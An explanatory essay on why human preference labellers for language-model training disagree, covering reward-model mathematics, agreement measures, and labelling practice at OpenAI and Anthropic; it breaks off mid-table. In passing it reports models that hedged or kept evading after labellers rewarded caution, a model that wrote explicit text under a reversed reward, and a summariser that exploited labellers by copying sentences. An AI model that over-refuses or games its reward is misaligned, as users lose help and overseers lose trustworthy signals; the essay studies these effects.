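# Personal values and shared guidelines as sources of disagreement among human preference labellers

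## How preference labels are made and how agreement is measured

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude rely in part on people who read two responses to the same prompt and record which one is better. Each record is a preference label, and the person who makes it is a labeller (many papers write annotator, rater or crowdworker). Training then pushes the model towards the kind of response that labellers chose. Labellers often disagree, and there are three main explanations. They may have different values and tastes, they may interpret an employer's instructions differently, or they may have no settled preference to report.

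In an invented item (one thing to judge, here a prompt with two responses), a woman writes that her 79-year-old father has had two minor collisions this year and refuses to stop driving. She asks whether she should take away his keys. Response A says yes, and explains how to do it and how to arrange other transport. Response B suggests a driving assessment and a talk with his doctor, and leaves the decision to the family. Two labellers read both responses carefully but pick different ones.

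The two labellers could disagree for different reasons and still leave the same pair of labels in the dataset. The first may put the safety of strangers on the road above an old man's independence, while the second does not. Or they may agree about the father but differ over the guidelines, the written instructions, examples and later rulings that tell labellers how to judge. One rule may call for a direct answer while another warns against making personal decisions for the user, and nobody has said which takes priority. Or neither labeller may have much of a view, because both responses seemed fine but they had to choose one. On a second reading, the two might well swap choices.

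### From the developer to the labeller

A developer can hire labellers itself or use a vendor, a company that recruits, trains and manages them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical purchase from a vendor. The two companies sign a contract and agree on long, detailed instructions covering corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Both sides use the first weeks to narrow down what they want, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Labels from the first and fifth weeks may therefore reflect slightly different criteria, even when the same people made them.

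Outsiders rarely see how preference labels are made. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published instructions is still the set for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for that model through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a vendor, and chose them with a screening test. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also asked labellers to infer what the user had wanted and to use their own best judgment. By design, the labels combined personal judgment with company rulings, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the model followed the preferences of both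 the labellers and the researchers who instructed them.

They also changed the order of priorities between two stages of the project. Labellers were to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller could therefore favour a frank answer to a risky question at the first stage and mark it down at the second without changing her mind.

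The format of the label also varies. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Other projects use a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a plain win or loss before training, which removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. A scale with no tie also records a preference when the labeller has none. The preferred response isn't necessarily good, since both may be wrong and one less so.

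Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller, to limit cost. If the question about the father's keys had been among them, the dataset would probably have contained one verdict and no sign that the next labeller would have given the other.

### One score for each response

The labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. First, the developer trains a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Second, a separate reward model is trained on the preference labels to give a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Third, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for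 moving too far from its starting version. Labellers take no part in the third stage. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so it could not recover anything about the labellers that the reward model had missed.

To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a paper of 1952 on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

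Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

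The formula has no term for the labeller, so it gives the same result whether labellers are lastingly divided or all share the same indecision. Suppose that 70% of labellers would always pick A and 30% would always pick B. Now suppose instead that every labeller wavers, picking A seven times in ten. Both pools produce 70% of labels for A and a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that every labeller's choices follow one common probability model. They add that real labellers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

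The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the simplification, calling the model deliberately minimal and noting that it is not meant as a claim that human values are literally a single quantity. That is fair as a description of the mathematics, but a developer who trains a language model to maximise the score has to accept the effects of whatever the score leaves out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses these effects. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model, and the labeller's identity is one of its main cases. It proves that, with hidden context, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives.

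Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from well-off families. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, and most would rather see something else. With invented numbers, say the grant information is worth 0 and the other content 1 to 80% of users, while the values are 10 and 0 for the remaining 20%. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8. The labels still favour the other content by 80 to 20, because each comparison records which option a user prefers but not how strongly, and the chatbot learns to say less about the grant.

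Statisticians have proposed ways to account for differences between labellers. The most common one in the survey by Liu and colleagues multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a reliability figure for each labeller. A labeller with a high figure follows the scores closely, and one with a figure near zero chooses almost at random. This helps with carelessness but does little for a principled minority. For any positive figure, the model still treats the higher-scoring response as the more likely choice, so it rates a labeller who consistently disagrees for good reasons as unreliable. Personalised reward models let the scores themselves depend on information about the labeller, which the developer must have kept. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what hidden types of labeller a pool contains, and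 that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

### Human labels beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Human labels are no longer the only signal in this kind of training. On mathematics and coding tasks, a program can often check the answer, and developers reward the model for passing. On other tasks, they may use another language model as the judge. In Constitutional AI, a widely cited example, the judge follows a written list of principles. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a variant for open-ended tasks, in which an AI judge scores a response against a rubric of explicit criteria and the scores add up to a reward.

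According to Liu and colleagues, automatic checks have not replaced human labellers because such checks work only where an answer is objectively right or wrong and do not cover helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see a growing reliance on human feedback for the same reason. AI judges compete more directly with human labellers because they do work on these open-ended tasks. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course that AI-generated data "took over" once models of the GPT-4 class could produce it reliably, because it is cheaper and arrives faster. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and criticises how little they disclose. The two accounts are hard to reconcile from outside because, as Lambert writes in his textbook,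 nobody has made public the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models.

How labelling is divided between people and AI is somewhat clearer than the share each does. According to a summary of Lambert's chapter by his book's publisher, Manning, human labels are noisy but lean little in any one direction, AI labels have little noise but a stronger lean, and some developers send the hard or sensitive items to people and leave the bulk to AI. If that practice is common, the items that still reach human labellers are the ones on which people are most likely to differ. Human labels are also the standard for judging AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a small human-labelled set beside a larger AI-labelled one and defines bias as any departure of the AI's preferences from the human ones, which assumes that there is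 a single set of human preferences.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two labellers give the same label, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two labellers. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and compare them with an earlier project on summaries, in which the researchers themselves agreed 73% of the time. All three figures measure agreement within one group working on the same project, so they cannot show what would happen if a different company wrote the guidelines.

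A percentage flatters, because two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two labellers, takes the expected luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two labellers agreed 73% of the time, and 50% agreement was expected by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. On this scale, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

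Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each answer. When the order of the two responses is random, each labeller should pick the first about as often as the second, so chance agreement is about 50%. If two labellers both answer "no" 80% of the time to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response is harmful, they would agree by chance on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. If the form offers A, B and a tie, and labellers use all three equally often, chance agreement falls to a third and kappa rises to about 0.6. Comparing kappas from studies with different forms is therefore risky.

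*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) names two further measures that developers use, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. It suits unordered categories and a fixed number of labels per item, though different people can label different items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with graded scales and when some items have more labels than others. It can count "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than "A much better" against "B much better", whereas a plain percentage would treat them the same.

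Whether a developer should want high agreement depends on the labellers' role, which is Coyne's subject. If their job is to extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, or to establish a fact, they ought to converge, and agreement is a sensible check. If they stand in for a population with varied views, there is no reason to expect much agreement, and selecting labellers for it would discard the information the developer set out to collect.

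Even where agreement is the right thing to look for, it measures consistency, not correctness. Labellers who all follow the same bad rule agree perfectly. A probable example is InstructGPT, which hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test this. If they are right, labellers who followed the instruction faithfully would have raised the agreement rate and made the model worse.

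The same low agreement figure can have different causes. If every item divided the labellers 84 to 16, two of them picked at random would agree 73% of the time, and kappa would be 0.46. Both figures would be the same if 46% of items were unanimous and the rest split the labellers evenly. With an 84 to 16 split on every item, they would also be the same whether the minority were always the same people, who hold different values from the rest, people who read one rule in the guidelines their own way, or whoever happened to waver at the time.

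## The view that labellers disagree because their values and tastes differ

On this view, the two labellers who disagreed about the father's car keys both did their job. The question has no single right answer, each had a reason for her choice, and their disagreement gives the developer accurate information about how people see the question, which a majority vote discards. Researchers who hold this view accept that labellers sometimes misread or misclick and that better training would prevent some of these errors, but they claim that most disagreement would remain.

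### How disagreement came to count as information

The argument grew out of work on medical text. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people to read medical sentences and say how two marked terms were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, used in patients with severe kidney failure, to signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some readers said the agents cause the disease, and others said it is a side effect. The official definitions separate the two relations, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Nobody disagreed about a plainer sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Disagreement therefore helped identify the unclear sentences, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that it was "not noise but signal".

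Aroyo and Welty also objected to the usual remedy of writing longer guidelines. One set, which took more than a year to write, told annotators to assume that geographical relations never change. Under this rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who apply the rule will agree with one another but contradict a natural reading of the sentence. Aroyo and Welty preferred short instructions and many annotators, and found that the spread of answers stabilized at about 15 to 20 people per sentence.

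After setting aside the least clear sentences, they still marked a worker as low quality if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other worker. Several like-minded workers in the minority would pass this test, but a lone worker with an unusual and well-founded view might not.

These disagreements were about what a sentence means and need not have involved anyone's values. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Many of these differences need not involve values either. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that two answers cannot both be right. Labels may vary because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are correct. Only genuine disagreement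 clearly involves values or tastes, and an unsure annotator may have no settled view. Human label variation is therefore not, on its own, evidence that labellers' values differ.

Plank leaves open how to tell an error from a legitimate minority answer. In one dataset, 100 annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 said it might or might not, and one said the two statements contradict each other. That person may have misclicked or read the statements in an unusual way, and the label is the same in either case.

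What counts as an error also depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build a statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that allows for either one truth shared by everybody or a separate truth for each person, and they include a test of which fits a given task better. At least one of the labellers in the car-keys case is wrong if the truth is shared, but if each labeller has her own truth, a label is wrong only when it misreports what she thinks.

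In the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe a field that first treated variation among labellers as noise to remove and later as a signal that could improve models. They want developers to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. This is a moral claim, so it would stand even if keeping the variation did nothing for a model's performance. But it doesn't cover variation caused by errors such as misclicks, which makes it more important to find out how much disagreement comes from values.

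### Several acceptable answers to one prompt

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, dropped the forced choice so that people who think both responses are fine would not be split. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups read prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short written reason. The researchers told them that there was no single correct answer and asked for their personal judgment. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

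Three people judged the three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority approval, so a procedure that keeps only the most popular response would have discarded at least one approved response. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts.

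The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic response. Two also accepted one that, according to Chua and colleagues' summary, explained the tension between national language identity and the norms of private business. Those participants could give a reason. But the study measured what people would accept, not what they preferred. Two people who accept both responses agree about what is acceptable, but might still prefer different ones.

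### Ten causes of diverging preferences

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used two existing datasets and released their individual labels, which had previously been available only in combined form. In MultiPref, 189 labellers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, compared about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four labellers judged each pair and could record a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US workers recruited through Scale AI scored responses one at a time for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Each of its 12,000 pairs had three to five labellers. Zhang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences by treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

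They called a pair diverging if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Some labellers significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences between labels much more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

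The share of diverging pairs depends partly on how many people judged each pair. If labellers leaned 84 to 16 on every pair and never chose a tie, two of them would split on 27% of pairs and four would split on 50%. Both datasets, like the InstructGPT figures, cover only differences between labellers within a single project.

To find out why labellers disagree, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives each cause's frequency and an example. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation and does not come from the study.

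| Cause | Example from the datasets | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response introduces itself, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% | Ambiguity |
| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: numbered points or headings | 20% | 32% | Taste |
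| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with more or less physics | 10% | 10% | Taste or background knowledge |
| Safety | "Acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet" | 16% | 0% | Value |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: one response says it cannot be solved, the other tries | 4% | 4% | Judgment of what the model can do |
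| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% | Value |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% | Value or taste |
| Errors in a response | A mathematical algorithm that one response gets wrong | 14% | 24% | Missed or differently weighed mistakes |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Their taxonomy's error category covers mistakes in the responses, which labellers may miss or judge more or less harshly. No category covers a labeller who was tired or clicked the wrong button. Two chatbot responses nearly always differ in length, layout or level of detail, so a reader looking for a sensible cause of a disagreement will usually find one, even when the real cause was carelessness.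 Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but the taxonomy was not built to measure that.

The causes are also the researchers' inferences from reading the pairs, not reasons the labellers gave. Agreement among the three researchers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets of causes, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement shows that the categories are usable, but three people can agree on a plausible cause that did not affect the labels. The researchers also did not assign causes to pairs on which labellers agreed. If the responses in those pairs differed in length just as often, length would explain little of the disagreement.

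A personal taste should also persist across items. Someone who dislikes long answers should favour the shorter one on necklaces, hot pot and most other subjects. MultiPref labellers judged an average of about 225 examples each, which is enough to look for such habits, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Without one, we cannot distinguish a stable preference for short answers from a choice that the same person would reverse a week later.

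### Where tastes end and values begin

Most of the causes in the table are not values, even if the table is correct about all of them. A value is a lasting view of what is right or important, while a taste is a liking for a style, length or format, with no moral or political content. Verbosity and format, two of the most common causes, seem to be matters of taste. An underspecified prompt can cause disagreement without a difference in either, because two people with the same values and tastes can still read "pretend you are a postgresql server" differently.

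Disagreements over refusals come closest to being disagreements about values. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should describe ways of physically disciplining a pet probably disagree about how to treat animals, or about how far a chatbot should police its users. But HelpSteer2 had no cases in two of the four refusal categories. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and this may explain much of the difference between the two datasets. If so, the amount of value disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on which prompts the developer chooses.

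Xu and colleagues treat differences over accuracy, conciseness, empathy and "even stylistic tone" as expressions of the plurality of human values. One of their two examples is a request for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response goes straight to the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, and the other begins by remarking that blue cocktails are fun to make. Choosing between them doesn't seem to involve a moral or political view. In their other example, one response denies that a language model would need a body to be sentient, while the other leaves the question open. A labeller's choice there could rest on a belief about sentience or a preference for caution, neither of which is obviously a value.

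Developers have a practical reason to distinguish tastes from values. A chatbot can satisfy both people who like short answers and people who like long ones by letting users choose the length. Letting users choose its advice on how to treat pets would satisfy fewer people, because those who object to hitting animals also object to other people doing it.

It can still be hard to tell from the text alone whether a preference reflects a value or a taste. A labeller may reward a long answer because she thinks patients are entitled to full information about their treatment. In the car-keys example, the response that suggests a driving assessment might also be the longer one. A researcher could then attribute the disagreement to verbosity when the labellers were divided over public safety and an old man's independence.

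Labellers may also share the same values but weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training models for both helpfulness and safety, crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This is some evidence of different weights, since people who agree on which response is safer may still differ over how much safety should count. But a single overall question is also vaguer, which could itself lower agreement. Disagreement remained high even on the separate questions, so different weights can explain only part of it.

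### Anthropic's assistant of 2022

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave labellers unusual freedom in an early project. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not try to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

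Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response for the helpfulness data, and for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. About 30 regular workers received the high-priority tasks. The researchers spot-checked how well people wrote and did not select workers for agreement, because they expected good writers who held interesting conversations to also be good judges.

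When the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects. The figure measures agreement between the company's researchers and its workers, not among the workers, so it is not directly comparable to the 73% for InstructGPT's labellers.

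Another result is evidence against a simple clash of values between the two groups. Anthropic's largest preference model (its name for a reward model) was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the crowdworkers as a whole had held different values from the researchers, a model trained on their choices should have reproduced the difference. More probably, individual workers' choices varied around a view that the researchers largely shared, and training averaged out some of the variation. That variation could come from personal tastes or from inconsistency. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample of the data.

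Hard topics probably added to the disagreement. When crowdworkers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed such topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dropping workers for low agreement might have removed the ones who asked the most demanding questions.

Written instructions limited the workers' freedom by forbidding them to reward false statements and giving them worked examples with verdicts. In one example, a model without internet access quotes $317 for a flight, and the verdict is that the response is terrible. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with regular workers over Slack. Despite the instructions, crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained dead web links. The labels therefore reflected a mix of personal judgment, company rules and workers' failures to check the responses.

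Anthropic narrowed this freedom within the year. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), it instructed crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Crowdworkers on the earlier project had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and according to *Constitutional AI*, this had taught the assistant to keep evading for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues' earlier paper is evidence of how one company worked in early 2022, but it is weak evidence of how that company collects labels now.

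### What developers could do with individual labels

The first recommendation is to keep each person's label. Plank asks researchers to release individual labels, even if only for part of a dataset, along with whatever they can responsibly disclose about the labellers and the time each label took. Xu and colleagues say developers should recruit labellers as survey organisations recruit respondents, by defining the population they want to represent and setting quotas for groups within it. They also want ties recorded, to distinguish labellers who find two responses equally good from labellers who disagree about which is better.

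With several labels per pair, a developer can train a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response where an ordinary reward model predicts one. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the score of response A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The difference between two scores is then also normal:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

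Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. Training sets it higher for pairs that more labellers called a tie. A difference between the scores of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the labels people gave.

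Suppose the average difference between two responses is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If it is 2, the model predicts only 20% ties, with about 23% of labellers strongly favouring each response. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the spread could identify pairs on which labellers significantly disagreed. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random such pair as more divisive than a random pair on which labellers agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and was no worse than ordinary models at predicting which response a labeller would choose. A variant that predicts how many labellers will give each score from 1 to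 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even this variant misranks more than a third of such comparisons.

A model that predicts disagreement can be used to remove divisive prompts from tests in which an AI judge picks the better response. On MultiPref, such a judge named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, one such test. On 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the complying response every time. A model whose developer had decided that it should refuse in disputed cases would lose marks for doing so.

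A distributional model predicts that people will disagree, but it does not show who will take which side. Like an ordinary reward model, it also cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between people from individuals wavering in their own judgements.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic, trains a system on individual labels to predict how each annotator would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of annotators who fit it. For the question about the car keys, a developer could require that half the jurors be over 70. That works only if age, or whatever else defines the jury, is related to how people judge the item. Developers who choose different juries could also reach opposite verdicts from the same labels.

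## The view that labels follow the guidelines and routines of the organisation

On this view, a label reflects the employer's idea of a good answer more than the labeller's own. The company that pays the labeller to read the question about the father's car keys recruits people who seem likely to share its idea of a good answer. It gives them written rules, corrects their mistakes, and stops sending work to those who keep making them. The people who remain mostly give the answer the company wants, whatever they would say to a friend with the same problem.

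On this view, labellers at one company should agree fairly often, and two companies with different rules should get different labels from similar people. Sociologists have made a similar argument about journalists, who learn from their newsroom what counts as news. When colleagues still disagree, the usual explanation is a gap in the rules. If nobody has decided how far a chatbot should go in advising families, each labeller has to decide for herself.

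Developers' papers mostly cover single projects. They show how a company gets its labellers to agree, but measuring the effect of different instructions requires an experiment that varies them.

### Recruitment and screening

InstructGPT is the best documented case. To choose labellers, Ouyang and colleagues first flagged the sensitive items in a set of prompts and responses, meaning any likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. Candidates then did the same, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also measured agreement on rankings of responses by overall quality. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. To pass, a candidate needed roughly 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6, although the researchers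 applied these cutoffs loosely.

The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. They wanted a team whose members could together cover many groups. For legal reasons they could not hire people by demographic category, so they used this question to add variety to a team that the agreement tests selected for similarity to the researchers.

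A cutoff can raise average agreement with the researchers without changing anyone's judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the candidates agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons and the other half on 65%. On a long enough test, a cutoff of 75% removes everyone in the lower half, and average agreement rises from 72.5% to 80%.

Screening of this kind is an organisational routine, but it works through the labellers' own values and tastes. If the researchers think that adult children should respect a parent's independence, candidates who agree will pass more often. Someone who explains labels by personal values could reply that the labels still express the labellers' values, and that the company has only chosen which people do the labelling. That seems right, because candidates pass on the strength of their own values, even though the team has those values because of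 the test the company chose.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes similar screening as standard practice. Researchers check that labellers agree with one another and then keep only those who also agree closely with experts. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on a model that looks up answers on the web, candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Five of the project's 56 contractors produced about half of the data, so one person's tastes could show in the finished model despite the screening.

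### Guidelines, worked examples and rulings

Guidelines matter most where two aims conflict. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, labellers generally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But they were to choose a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not "high stakes". The guidelines gave loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice as examples of high stakes.

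This rule does not settle the car-keys question. Response A, which includes a plan for taking away the keys, might be much more helpful than Response B and slightly riskier. The rule would then favour A unless the subject is high stakes. An old man's driving is not on the list of high-stakes subjects, but it is close to a medical question and arguably a legal one, so two labellers could follow the rule faithfully and choose differently. For borderline cases, the guidelines told labellers to use their best judgment and ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which lets their own tastes affect the choice.

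Other rules leave less room for personal values. The guidelines in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) included a preference for the present tense in summaries. Few people have strong feelings about the tense of a book summary, so if the labels favoured the present tense, the rule is probably the reason.

An accident at OpenAI suggests how closely labels can follow a rule. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained an early model, GPT-2, to continue passages of fiction in a happy mood. They told labellers to reject any sexually explicit continuation, however cheerful. When a programming error reversed the reward, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocent. The reversal could hardly have had this effect unless the labellers had consistently marked such text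 down. However, no group of labellers worked without the rule, and many people looking for the happiest continuation would have avoided explicit text anyway.

Worked examples can convey preferences that nobody has put into words. Ziegler and colleagues sent their vendor, Scale AI, only a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. For summaries of Reddit posts, they wrote little more than that a good summary is useful, accurate and makes sense on its own, so labellers had to learn the researchers' other preferences from the examples.

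When neither rules nor examples settle a case, labellers can ask for a ruling. InstructGPT's researchers gave rulings in a chat room, and they kept the team small partly to make this kind of contact easier. In the project on summarising books, a second labeller often gave detailed comments on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Discussing a case can greatly increase agreement on it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. These figures don't show whether discussion also makes people agree more often on later cases they haven't discussed, which matters more to a developer.

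### Test items, consensus and removal

Scale AI also checked its workers throughout the 2019 project. It first taught the task to a few trusted labellers, who judged a large batch of items. Scale kept the items on which several of these labellers agreed and mixed them into its freelancers' work as tests, which the freelancers at first could not tell from real items. It updated an estimate of each freelancer's reliability, adjusted the number of test items accordingly, and removed people who did badly. Sometimes it also compared labels with a small set that the researchers had made.

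A freelancer fails such a test if she departs from the consensus, even for a good reason. But the test only includes items that the trusted labellers agreed about. If they had disagreed about the car-keys question, it would never have become a test item, and no freelancer would have lost work over her answer. These checks are therefore better at removing careless people than at removing disagreement over contested questions.

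Quality checks also make labellers appear to agree more than they did. Ziegler and colleagues write that the vendor discarded the data of low-quality workers and that customers see none of these details. A customer who calculates the agreement rate from the delivered labels measures agreement only among the workers who passed the checks.

The label format affects how well such checks work. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues note that if many scores fell on a few numbers, such as 7 and 8, labellers could use simple strategies to get past the filter.

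Labellers can also converge on a standard that nobody chose. The summarising model from 2019 copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The guidelines are partly responsible, because under them labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not what to do about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a shortcut, because it is quick to do. Quality control was harder because Scale had to return labels quickly while the model was still training, and the researchers did not notice the problem in time. If they are right, the shared habit came from the conditions of the work and had little to do with the labellers' values or the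 written rules.

How often labellers agreed with the researchers who employed them is a rough indication of how much supervision achieves overall. The table compares this agreement across projects that supervised their labellers in different ways. Kappa adjusts for the number of responses labellers chose from, which was four in the 2019 project and two in the others.

| Project | How the researchers guided labellers | Agreement with researchers | Chance level | Kappa |
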